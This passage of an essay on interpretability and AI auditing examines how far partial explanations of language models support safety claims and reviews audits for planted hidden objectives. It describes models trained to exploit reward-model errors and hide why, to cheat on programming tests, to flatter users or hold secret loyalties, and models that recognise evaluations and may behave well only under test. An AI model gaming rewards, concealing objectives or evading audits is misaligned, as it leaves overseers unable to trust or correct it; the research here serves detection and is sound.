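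People can also misunderstand the features. Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled several features for addition when they looked only at example texts. They took one to represent sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Testing every pair of two-digit numbers let them correct such mistakes, but no similarly complete test exists for a feature related to refusing requests. Reconstruction scores don't depend on the labels, so people may understand a smaller share of a network than they can reconstruct.

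Finally, a replacement could have no error on its training text and still compute its results differently from the original. Ameisen and colleagues checked for this by changing activations in both models and comparing the effects. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later but differed more and more in later layers. The researchers treat the graphs as hypotheses that experiments on the original model have to confirm.

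### Trained dictionaries and random ones

A score is more informative if researchers know what a bad explanation would get. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, which contain no learned mechanisms. They scored the resulting features with the kind of test Goodfire later used on neurons, in which a language model predicts activations from a written description of the feature. In many cases, particularly for larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones.

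This is probably because text has structure of its own. A random network still responds consistently to the word "Tuesday", so an autoencoder can find a feature for it. Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the standard scores did not capture. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, which suggests they were more abstract, while in random models they mostly continued to respond to one or a few.

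In their experiment with artificial activations, Korznikov and colleagues could check the recovered features against the true ones, which were 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions. They made each activation by adding together about 20 of these directions. The most common features appeared in about 6% of activations, and the rarest in about 3 in a million. The researchers then trained four kinds of autoencoder on the activations. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

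Reconstruction can succeed without the right features because the same activation has many descriptions. The activation (3, 4, 0) is 5 times (0.6, 0.8, 0), but it is also 3 times (1, 0, 0) plus 4 times (0, 1, 0). Both descriptions are exact, and you can't tell from the activation alone which one matches the features that produced it. In a second experiment, where all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. Another design recovered only 3 of the 3,200 but still explained about two-thirds of the variance.

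Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues used partly random dictionaries as a baseline. In one version, training could move each direction no more than about 37 degrees from a random starting point. For one kind of autoencoder trained on Gemma-2-2B, this version explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for a normal dictionary. For another kind, language models could use its feature descriptions almost as accurately as those from a normal dictionary (0.88 against 0.90). Across their tests, the restricted dictionaries also did about as well as normal ones at changing one fact about a subject without disturbing others.

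These dictionaries weren't completely random, however. In a space of thousands of dimensions, most pairs of directions are nearly at right angles, so moving a direction by 37 degrees leaves room for some learning. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, explained variance dropped to 58%, so training does improve the dictionary. But the experiment undermines the inference from good scores to correct features, because dictionaries that could not move far from random directions got similar scores.

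Some of the problem may come from stopping dictionary training too early. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2026) describes dictionaries for a small network trained on addition modulo 113. Reconstruction stopped improving after about 20 passes through the data, but dictionaries trained from different random starting points kept growing more alike for over 1,000 passes, until they were about 2.4 times as similar as random dictionaries. A researcher who stopped after 20 passes would have had features that depended largely on chance. Disagreement between dictionaries is a good reason to doubt that their features are the network's own, though agreement doesn't prove that they are.

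### Features in combination

Neel Nanda's objection to the work on clean neurons was that harmless-looking parts may combine into something harmful. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) studied a simpler version of this problem in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*. They tested whether researchers who know the effect of each feature can predict the effect of several together.

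For each prompt, the researchers took the 16 most active features and removed a sample of 384 of the 65,536 possible subsets, one subset at a time. They used 256 of these to estimate how much each feature contributed to a behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and then predicted the effects of removing the other 128 by adding up the contributions. The share of the variation that this method fails to predict is 0 if features act independently, and grows as they interact.

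The results mostly favoured sparse autoencoders. Ma and colleagues tested six behaviours in each of three language models. Across these 18 settings, adding up separate contributions ranked the subsets almost perfectly, with an average correlation of 0.98. As a baseline, they described the same part of the activation with randomly rotated directions. The autoencoder's features had less unpredicted variation than the random directions in every setting, so they were clearly better by this measure at least. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the median was about 2%, compared with 12% for the random directions.

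Summing separate effects worked much less well when the researchers steered a model by adding features to its activations. They tested combinations of 16 features on 1,400 exam questions. The sums left 64% of the variation unpredicted, and the correlation between predicted and actual rankings was only 0.59. Allowing for interactions between pairs as well raised the correlation to 0.78. Testing each of these features alone would have given an investigator a poor idea of what they did together.

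Ma and colleagues also compared six autoencoders for the same layer of a smaller model, to see whether better reconstruction goes with more predictable joint effects of features. The correlation between unexplained variance and errors in predicting joint effects was between −0.11 and 0.03, which shows that reconstruction quality is a poor guide to how features combine. But they left the residual in place while they removed features, which gave it less opportunity to cause errors, so the result doesn't show that the residual is unimportant for behaviour.

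### Whether poor scores count against partial explanation

Defenders of partial explanation can reply that these results are about particular tools and tests. Korznikov and colleagues say their findings are a critique of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". A trained dictionary that scores about the same as a nearly random one may still be better in ways the test can't detect. Even if every sparse autoencoder failed, other partial explanations could succeed. Researchers didn't use a dictionary to find the circuit of about 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement, for example.

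This reply is right, but it applies equally to good scores. Someone who blames the test for a score of 71% with few correct features can't then cite 98% of loss recovered as evidence that an explanation is nearly complete. The reply also depends on better tools being possible. Some evidence supports this, for example TopK's results on artificial data, but the constant error that Gao and colleagues found suggests that more features alone won't be enough.

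Using several tests together would be one improvement. Barez and colleagues propose evaluating explanations on five dimensions. But if the tests all average over the same ordinary text, they could all miss the same rare direction.

Another approach would be to state the error for a particular quantity over a particular range of conditions, as physicists do for the ideal gas law. For a network, that would mean choosing a behaviour and a set of inputs, then finding the largest change that the omitted part makes to that behaviour on any of those inputs. An average is enough for someone who wants to know how a model usually chooses between "is" and "are", but not for someone who wants to know whether the model ever does something, because a single exception changes the answer.

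## Which safety claims a partial explanation can support

An explanation that leaves out half of a network may be good enough for one use and useless for another. Many philosophers of science therefore judge a model by whether it serves a stated use, which they call adequacy for purpose, rather than by its overall accuracy. On one definition, a model is adequate if a given kind of user, following a given method in given circumstances, is very likely to achieve the purpose with it, so one right answer isn't enough. If 5% of language models have a hidden objective, an auditor who clears every model without looking will be right about 95% of them, but this method is inadequate for finding hidden objectives because it never finds any.

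In safety work, an explanation is usually meant to support a claim about a model. The importance of what the explanation leaves out depends on the claim's logical form.

### Five kinds of claim

| Claim | Example | How the residual can undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| A mechanism exists | The model has an intermediate step for "Texas" | It can't, once an experiment on the original model confirms the step |
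| An output had a certain cause | The model answered "Austin" because of that step | By containing another cause of the same answer |
| One model is better than another | The new version has fewer harmful mechanisms | By hiding more in one model than in the other |
| A failure is rarer than some rate | The model fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests | By producing different behaviour on requests unlike the tested ones |
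| No hidden objective exists | Nothing in the model pursues a concealed goal | By containing a single one |

A partial explanation can support the claim that a model contains a particular mechanism, even if much of the model remains unexplained. For example, the experiment that swapped Texas for California in Claude 3.5 Haiku gave good evidence that the model identifies the state as an intermediate step, despite a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

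People often infer more than existence, though. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested two language models on 400 patient cases, 144 of which contained a hazard such as a drug interaction or a heart emergency. One model, Qwen 2.5 7B, flagged only 65 of the hazards. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's activations, to separate hazardous cases from harmless ones. It scored 0.982 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But they had trouble using this information to correct the model. Their best intervention fixed 19 of the 79 missed hazards but made the model miss 4 of the 65 it had caught. Adjusting 20 sparse autoencoder features associated with hazards fixed none.

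Both results need caution. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that detected only the source of a text would score about 0.83, so part of the 0.982 may have nothing to do with hazards. The autoencoder was also poor, since it was trained on only about 63,000 activations and used an average of 1,455 features per token. Still, the claim that the activations distinguish these cases is weaker than the claim that the model uses this information, and neither implies that anyone can correct the model.

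A partial explanation can also support claims about what caused an output, even when much of the network remains unexplained. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misbehaviour on existing alignment tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and understood very little of the rest of the model, but they had good evidence that recognising the tests contributed to the perfect score. The evidence that 8% was the true rate was weaker, because the intervention removed the recognition only partly and may have had side effects.

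It is harder to show that something was not a cause than to show that it was. When researchers disable one component of a network, others sometimes compensate, an effect called self-repair. So if disabling a component changes nothing, that doesn't prove the component had no role.

A method can reliably compare the safety of two models only if it misses about as much in both. Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical team that examines 1,000 features, chosen for their relevance to malicious behaviour, after a round of safety training. The team finds none that cause deception and concludes that the model has become safer. But features with harmless-looking descriptions can also contribute to deception, and safety training may change how much the method misses. Suppose the old model had 10 harmful mechanisms, of which the team found 7. If the new model has 12 that are harder to detect, the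 team may find only 4 and wrongly conclude that it is safer. The Dutch nitrogen model made comparisons misleading in the same way, because it undercounted pollution from roads but not from farms.

Testers can often show that a failure is rare without any explanation of the network. If n randomly chosen requests produce no failures, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, so 3,000 tests without a failure support a limit of 1 in 1,000. Whatever a partial explanation leaves out doesn't weaken this inference, because testers run the whole model. But the limit applies only to requests chosen in the same way as the test requests. It may also be too high for a widely used model, since even a failure rate of one in a million means 1,000 failures in a billion requests.

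Attackers make the sampling problem worse because they try to cause failures. In a 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Neel Nanda discussed a probe that detected harmful requests about 99.9% of the time, including some disguised in ways that were new to it. Nanda warned that people would probably be too impressed by this. Attackers had had little practice against such probes, so the figure might fall once they had more.

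A single counterexample anywhere would refute the claim that a model has no hidden objective. Researchers confirmed the step for Texas despite a residual of 20%, but a residual of 0.01% could be enough to hide an objective, because a direction that is rarely active barely affects the averages.

### Nanda's argument against ruling out deception

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has linked the difficulty of ruling out harmful behaviour to people's ignorance of how models work. According to Amodei, the risks would be much easier to address if models were interpretable. Nanda used to hope that interpretability could provide strong assurances of this kind, but told 80,000 Hours that this no longer seemed realistic. The argument runs roughly as follows:

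1. To rule out deception by inspecting a model, people must understand so much of it that too little is left to contain any deception.
2. People will not understand that much of a large language model.
3. So people cannot rule out deception by inspecting a large language model.

The second premise is a forecast, which Nanda bases on the complexity researchers have found inside networks and on the disappointing results of attempts to understand them fully. AI systems that do interpretability research might prove it wrong, since they could examine far more of a network than people can.

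The first premise has to specify a percentage, and it isn't clear whether 90%, 99% or 99.99% would be enough. For scale, the subject-verb agreement circuit uses about 200 of Llama 3.1 8B's 459,000 neurons. Understanding 99% of the model's neurons would leave 4,590, enough for more than 20 circuits of that size. Understanding 99.9% would leave 459, enough for two, and understanding 99.99% would leave 46. But nobody knows whether a hidden objective would need more or fewer neurons than a rule of grammar. It could also use neurons that researchers think they understand, in combinations they haven't studied.

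In a simpler example from their survey, Barez and colleagues imagine investigators who report finding no circuit for deception after analyzing only 30% of the model's computation. Such a circuit may still exist in the other 70%. Barez and colleagues recommend that investigators state what they examined, for instance by reporting that they found no such circuit among the 10% of connections with the highest influence scores. They add that searching a replacement model supports only a claim about the replacement.

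The 30% figure is hypothetical, and Barez and colleagues assume that someone could measure it. There is no agreed way to do so, as the different measures of coverage show.

### Whether an objective could fit in the residual

Nanda's argument treats the unexplained part as a place where an objective could hide. This is more plausible for some objectives than others.

A model that secretly steered users towards one company's products would have to recognise when a product is relevant, identify the company's version and adjust its advice, in conversations on topics as different as shoes and insurance. This should leave traces in many parts of the network and on many inputs. If a search covers a random 30% of the places where traces could be, it has a 70% chance of missing any particular trace. With ten independent traces, the chance of missing all of them is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%.

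Real traces are unlikely to be independent. An autoencoder with no feature for the company will miss it in every conversation, and investigators who misunderstand a feature once will probably misunderstand it everywhere. Even so, an objective that affects much of what a model does is hard to fit into a small residual, because it would have to influence many outputs through parts of the network that seem to contribute almost nothing to them.

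The model that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 is a much harder case, because the connection between the date and the insecure code may be small and rarely active. In theory, someone who trains a model can plant behaviour that no efficient test will find.

Understanding how a model plans wouldn't necessarily reveal every goal it plans for, because a model can use the same planning ability for honest and dishonest ends. An optimist might argue that a sophisticated hidden objective needs planning and an understanding of the situation, and that networks probably handle such demanding tasks with well-organised mechanisms. That may be true of the planning, but an explanation of it could still miss the hidden objective.

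Inspection is therefore likely to work best on objectives that affect many outputs, and these are also the objectives that ordinary testing is most likely to catch. A model might still conceal such an objective during tests, in which case inspection could add a great deal. Asking the model is not a reliable alternative because, according to Barez and colleagues, its own reports cannot establish that it has no hidden objective.

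### How much a clean audit should change the estimate

Passing an audit can be evidence against a hidden objective even if the audit can't rule one out. Suppose 5% of models have a hidden objective, and an audit flags 70% of those and no harmless models. Out of 10,000 models, 500 have a hidden objective, and the audit flags 350 of them. The other 150 pass, along with all 9,500 harmless models. The chance that a model that passes has a hidden objective is therefore 150/9,650, or about 1.6%.

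| | Catches 30% | Catches 70% | Catches 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objectives found | 150 | 350 | 495 |
| Hidden objectives missed | 350 | 150 | 5 |
| Harmless models cleared | 9,500 | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| Chance that a cleared model has one | 3.6% | 1.6% | 0.05% |

In general, if p is the probability before the audit and d is the share of hidden objectives that the audit catches, then

probability after a clean result = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

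The conclusion depends heavily on the starting probability. If half of all models had hidden objectives, a model with a clean result from the 70% audit would still have about a 23% chance of having one. Nobody has a reliable base rate for hidden objectives in ordinary models, so the starting probability has to be a judgement.

False alarms matter less here. If the audit wrongly flagged 1% of harmless models, a model with a clean result would still have about a 1.6% chance of being harmful. But 95 of the 445 flagged models would be harmless, so investigators would need to confirm each finding with further experiments.

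An average detection rate can also hide large differences between kinds of objective. Suppose half of the 500 affect many outputs and half act only on rare inputs. If the audit catches 98% of the first group and 42% of the second, it still catches 70% overall, but 145 of the 150 it misses act only on rare inputs. Investigators would then learn little from another test of common inputs and would do better to look for unusual triggers.

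A second audit helps most if it has different weaknesses from the first. Two audits that each catch 70% of hidden objectives would together miss 9% if their failures were independent, which would reduce the probability from 5% to about 0.5%. If they miss exactly the same objectives, the probability stays at 1.6%, the same as after one audit. Two analyses based on the same sparse autoencoder are probably closer to the second case.

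These calculations also assume that researchers know how often the audit succeeds. They can measure this by auditing models in which they have planted objectives, but objectives that arise by accident in training may be easier or harder to find.

### How the cost of error sets the threshold

Whether 1.6% is low enough depends on what happens if the audit is wrong. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that accepting any scientific hypothesis involves a similar judgment. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison should require more evidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

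Philosophers call the risk of making such a mistake inductive risk. Heather Douglas, who has done much to develop the idea, points out that wrongly accepting a claim and wrongly rejecting one can both do harm. In *Values in Science*, she explains that it can be reasonable to accept a new treatment on weaker evidence if the disease is usually fatal and has no other treatment. People can demand stronger evidence if the disease is mild or already has a good treatment.

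The same reasoning gives a simple rule for releasing a model. Let D be the loss from withholding a harmless model, and H the loss from releasing one with a hidden objective. If p is the probability of a hidden objective, release has the lower expected loss when pH is less than (1 − p)D, which means

p < D / (D + H)

| H compared with D | Highest acceptable p | No audit (5%) | Clean 70% audit (1.6%) | Clean 99% audit (0.05%) |
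|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 9.1% | Release | Release | Release |
| 50 times | 2.0% | Withhold | Release | Release |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | Withhold | Withhold | Release |
| 10,000 times | 0.01% | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |

A partial explanation could therefore justify releasing a model to draft advertisements but not giving the same model control of a power grid. In the bottom row, the audit would have to catch about 99.8% of hidden objectives. Some people would reject the rule for irreversible disasters because they think no benefit from an early release could compensate for them. Barez and colleagues think developers should generally be free to deploy AI services that meet rigorously defined practical thresholds, without waiting for complete understanding, but they make an exception for high-stakes uses.

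Richard Jeffrey rejected Rudner's argument. He held that scientists should only assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave others to decide what to do. On this view, an auditor would report 1.6% without calling the model safe. That seems sensible, since an auditor has no special authority to decide how much risk the public should bear. But Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted that it is correct. The 1.6% figure depends on accepting that the audit catches 70% of hidden objectives, and someone had to decide that the evidence for this was good enough.

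Isaac Levi thought scientists should assess claims by shared standards of inference, without considering wider consequences. Someone who agrees with Levi can still accept the table, because releasing a model is an action and not just a belief.

The consequences of error can also affect choices that auditors make before they reach a conclusion. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas 2000) uses studies of dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, to argue that these consequences matter when scientists choose methods and characterise data. Interpretability researchers make similar choices when they set the penalty λ or decide how much of an attribution graph to prune. A setting that produces a short, readable explanation may suit someone studying grammar, but an auditor looking for a dangerous mechanism has reason to tolerate a longer explanation and more false leads.

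### Whether to aim for complete understanding

In 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had stopped trying to completely reverse engineer networks. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argued for grounding research in objective tasks connected to concrete safety goals. One such task is finding a goal that other researchers have deliberately trained into a model.

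The Google DeepMind team's experience with sparse autoencoders partly explains the change. The team spent much of 2024 on them and often measured progress by how well they reconstructed activations with a given number of features. In retrospect, it was unsure what a lower but non-zero error meant for anything researchers wanted to do. Practical tests were more informative. The team had expected classifiers built from a few autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, but mostly they didn't. Autoencoders did help researchers discover things they hadn't thought to look for, such as a model's representations of which people and places it knows facts about.

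In *Position* (2026), Peng, Movva and colleagues use this difference to reconcile the conflicting results. They argue that sparse autoencoders may be less effective for acting on known concepts but are especially powerful for discovering unknown ones. This fits the ranking of claims well. A discovery needs only one good feature, which researchers can then test in the original model, so a large residual doesn't invalidate it. An investigator who discovers nothing, however, has still searched only part of the model and can't rule out what the rest might contain.

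Nanda accepts that interpretability will not guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, but he told 80,000 Hours that nothing else will either. He compared such a guarantee to a promise that a particular person will never betray you. On this view, it makes sense to improve the odds by using several imperfect methods.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) argues that measuring success by practical results crowds out understanding, because interpretability methods then have to compete with techniques that ignore a model's internals and need fewer resources. Only the methods that do better in that comparison continue to be developed, even if other work would have taught researchers more.

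Leo Gao, who led the study of GPT-4 with 16 million features, defends the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares understanding a mechanism to using a debugger, which lets a programmer inspect a program as it runs, and testing behaviour to adding print statements, each of which gives a little information and may mislead. Gao also expects future AI systems to differ greatly from current ones, and argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when a new system will break it.

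A better understanding of a network could help people judge whether a low failure rate in tests will continue in new conditions, where evidence from behaviour alone is weakest. This second argument doesn't depend on ruling out every hidden objective.

Gao also points to progress. A well-known circuit from 2022 involved more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Newer work explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the newer circuits come from models specially trained to have few connections, so the comparison isn't exact. Gao concedes that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise.

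Sceptics doubt that complete understanding is possible. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that it may be intractable to explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for a person to grasp. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford essay, answers a similar objection by pointing out that people built neural networks, which are closed and deterministic systems. It argues that they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists aren't discouraged. This is a good reason to keep trying, but biologists can treat many diseases without a complete account of any human cell, and they rarely have to certify that an organism contains no undiscovered mechanism. Nanda uses the same comparison to argue for more modest aims.

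A commenter on Gao's essay suggests that, since nobody could hold every detail of a large model in mind, "full understanding" might mean being able to answer any specific question about the model, given enough time. But answering perfectly would require showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates the answer. The commenter thinks this is unattainable, and adds that self-repair makes even approximate answers hard to establish. The commenter still wants some researchers to pursue ambitious projects, partly because the results seem more likely to apply to future systems that work very differently.

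## What audits for hidden objectives have found

To measure how often audits succeed, researchers plant an objective in a model and check whether auditors who haven't been told the objective can identify it. Auditors have passed several of these tests, sometimes while explaining only a small part of the model. It is less clear whether the same methods would find an objective that nobody planted.

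### The 2025 auditing game

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game in which one group of researchers trained a model and four teams tried to find what was wrong with it. The hidden objective concerned reward models, AI systems that score a chatbot's answers during training in place of a human judge. The trainers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models make these errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

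The model also exploited the other five. The 52 behaviours are connected only by what the model had learned about reward models, so this is good evidence that it had acquired a general objective of getting high scores from them rather than 47 separate habits. The trainers also taught it never to reveal why it behaved this way.

The teams first explored the model freely. They were then told about one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the others. Three of the four teams succeeded, all by finding the small part of the training data that described the errors. The fourth team had no access to the training data and failed.

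The best team found these documents after one researcher worked for 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder. The researcher gave the model prompts about AI systems with worrying behaviours, looked at which features became active, and found one that responded to text about reward-model errors. Anthropic later found the same documents just as well from the same prompt using semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query and doesn't examine the model at all. This cast doubt on the initial impression that the autoencoder offered a way to extract knowledge the model was concealing.

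The autoencoder did better on the harder question of why the model put chocolate in an omelette. Searching the training data for similar text only produces recipes, but the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some for reward-model errors. Switching those features on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate.

Other methods needed no interpretability. When auditors wrote the start of a private-looking note for the model to continue, the continuation sometimes revealed that the model was avoiding any mention of reward models. When researchers had the model write both sides of a conversation, it revealed more in the user's turns than in its own.

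Real training data may not contain documents that explain what is wrong with a model. Anthropic also warns against drawing strong conclusions from the relative performance of four teams.

### Detection rates on 56 models

An AI agent can repeat an audit many times, which human teams can't do once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta. One version flatters every user, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on documents that describe it or on conversations that demonstrate it. They then trained versions of each model not to confess, using both a milder and a stronger method, which made 56 models.

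The auditing agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. With this tool, a second AI wrote many varied text openings, and the audited model continued them as plain text rather than replying as an assistant.

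Tools that read or alter activations helped much less, and their effect depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

| How the behaviour was planted | Training against confession | Average effect of internal tools on success |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 percentage points |
| Conversations | Milder | Almost none |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

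Some tools did better on particular models than on average. In one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts by chat, 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 of 16 with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. But no internal tool helped with the model that favoured Anthropic researchers. Having the model write the user's messages exposed that behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, because the model wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

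A tool can also find relevant evidence without improving the audit. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. A better agent might narrow the gap, so the results partly depend on how well Haiku 4.5 investigates.

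Chat may also do well because many models describe their own behaviour truthfully. *Pando* (2026), a benchmark that controls whether models with planted behaviours explain themselves honestly, found that questioning honest models worked at least as well as any internal method. When models gave no explanation or a misleading one, which is the more relevant case for a concealed objective, some internal methods helped, especially those that estimate how much each part of the input affects the output.

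The success rates in AuditBench don't show how often the agent would flag a harmless model, since every model had a planted behaviour and the agent had ten guesses. False alarms are a risk, because steering models towards honesty often made them report faults they didn't have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) included three models with no planted loyalty, and a set of fixed tests raised no false alarms on them. But those tests also missed the loyalty in models trained to have it, unless the auditor knew whom it served.

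These differences greatly affect how reassuring a clean audit is. The best tool found 86.6% of behaviours in the easiest group of models, while the average across tools in the hardest group was 22.2%. If the starting probability is 5%, as before, and there are no false alarms, a clean audit would lower it to about 0.7% at the first detection rate but only to 3.9% at the second.

### Natural language autoencoders

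A sparse autoencoder describes an activation as a list of features, which somebody then has to interpret. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the list with ordinary text. They started with two copies of the model they wanted to study. One, the verbalizer V, receives an activation x and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor R, sees only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation:

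x̂ = R(V(x))

Training minimizes the average squared error ‖x − x̂‖². The trained versions explained 60–80% of the variance, so they also left a residual.

This training doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. To keep it readable, the researchers first trained the verbalizer on summaries written by another model, and later penalised it for moving too far from that style.

The researchers edited the verbalizer's text to test whether it was related to the model's behaviour. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the text suggested that the model had already chosen "rabbit" as a rhyme. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the text, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. The edit worked only about half the time, with the model often ending the line in "mouse"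 or "house".

The method also helped explain why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The text referred to the user as a native Russian speaker well before the answer began. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language.

The most important result on hidden objectives concerns unspoken test awareness, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only for the test. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses, generated a description of each token's activation, and flagged the response if any description indicated that the model was being evaluated. More than 5% of responses were flagged on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't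 Say* reports that 26% of responses were flagged on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, compared with under 1% in ordinary conversations on Claude's website.

Nobody can directly observe whether a model has recognised a test, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed when it should. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations. Adding a direction associated with being tested raised it on all six evaluations where they tried this, and subtracting the direction lowered it.

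This is good evidence that the method detects something related to test awareness, but the percentages are rough. The grader has 50 chances to flag each response, so if it wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, it would flag about 5% of responses by mistake. The researchers estimated the background rate from programming sessions, where the method flagged 2 of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. The 26% result is therefore much more convincing than one just above 5%.

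The method can also miss awareness of a possible test that the model openly expresses. When Opus 4.6 was tested with an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the model mentioned that it might be in a test more often than the method detected this awareness. This is partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long. But even the descriptions of tokens next to the model's own statement did not mention a test, so when the method detects no awareness, that is weak evidence that awareness is absent.

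Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran the 2025 auditing game with an AI agent in place of the human teams. An agent with a natural language autoencoder could identify the objective without access to the model's training data, which the human team that failed had also lacked. The autoencoder had been trained only on general text. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same text did not reliably help.

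This is probably the strongest evidence so far that internal tools can find a planted objective, though the setup was favourable. The verbalizer started as a copy of the planted model, so it had already learned about the reward-model errors. The researchers also chose a layer where earlier work had found a relevant feature. At a later layer, the descriptions mentioned individual quirks but not reward models. An auditor who doesn't know the objective would have less reason to choose the right layer.

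### How much of the text is true

The descriptions often contain false details. Given a passage about Korean historical records, for instance, the verbalizer might name a particular chronicle that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more often true than claims about details, and they recommend reading the descriptions for themes. They also found that claims repeated across several tokens were more reliable.

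Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested whether reconstruction depends on the details of the descriptions. The July study used a published autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model. The autoencoder's descriptions scored 0.84 for reconstruction, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dingeto then replaced 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, with false ones. Only about 2% of the replacements made reconstruction noticeably worse. Paraphrasing a description did little harm, but removing its content words ruined the reconstruction, which suggests that the score depends on the description's general subject.

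The 2% is a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive. In one control, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If it missed specific claims at the same rate, the true figure would be about 7.5%, which is still low. A separate classifier was also about three times worse at recovering specific facts from the activations than at recovering the general subject. The verbalizer therefore probably made up many details that were not in the activation.

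Dingeto found a different problem in small artificial models whose correct descriptions were known exactly. In all five standard training runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which false wording carried information that only that reconstructor could use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found little evidence of such codes in their own autoencoders, since translating a description into French or shuffling its paragraphs did little harm to the reconstruction. Dingeto's result shows that reconstruction training can produce private codes, but it does not show that this happened in Claude.

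Later work supports the criticism about details. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measured error as the angle between the real and rebuilt activations. Replacing a description with one of a different activation increased the error by 23.86 degrees, while making one of its claims false increased it by only 0.06 degrees. Descriptions can therefore identify the right activation out of 40 almost every time and still contain false claims that barely increase the error.

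Researchers disagree about whether more training makes false claims more common. In Claude, the rate stayed roughly flat. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that unsupported details increased during standard training on other models, even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour. It proposes a different training signal that limits the increase. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims partly by letting the verbalizer read several layers and positions. They also found that long training could make the method worse at some auditing tasks.

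The verbalizer's false details matter less when an auditor only needs a general theme, such as whether a model has recognised a test, which the method handles relatively well. An auditor looking for a secret loyalty needs to know whom the model serves and what triggers the loyalty. The verbalizer is most likely to invent details of this kind, so the auditor would have to confirm them by experiment.

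### The J-lens

Anthropic researchers introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens produces a list of single words. For each word in the model's vocabulary, it finds the direction in a layer's activations that makes the model more likely to produce that word, immediately or later in the text.

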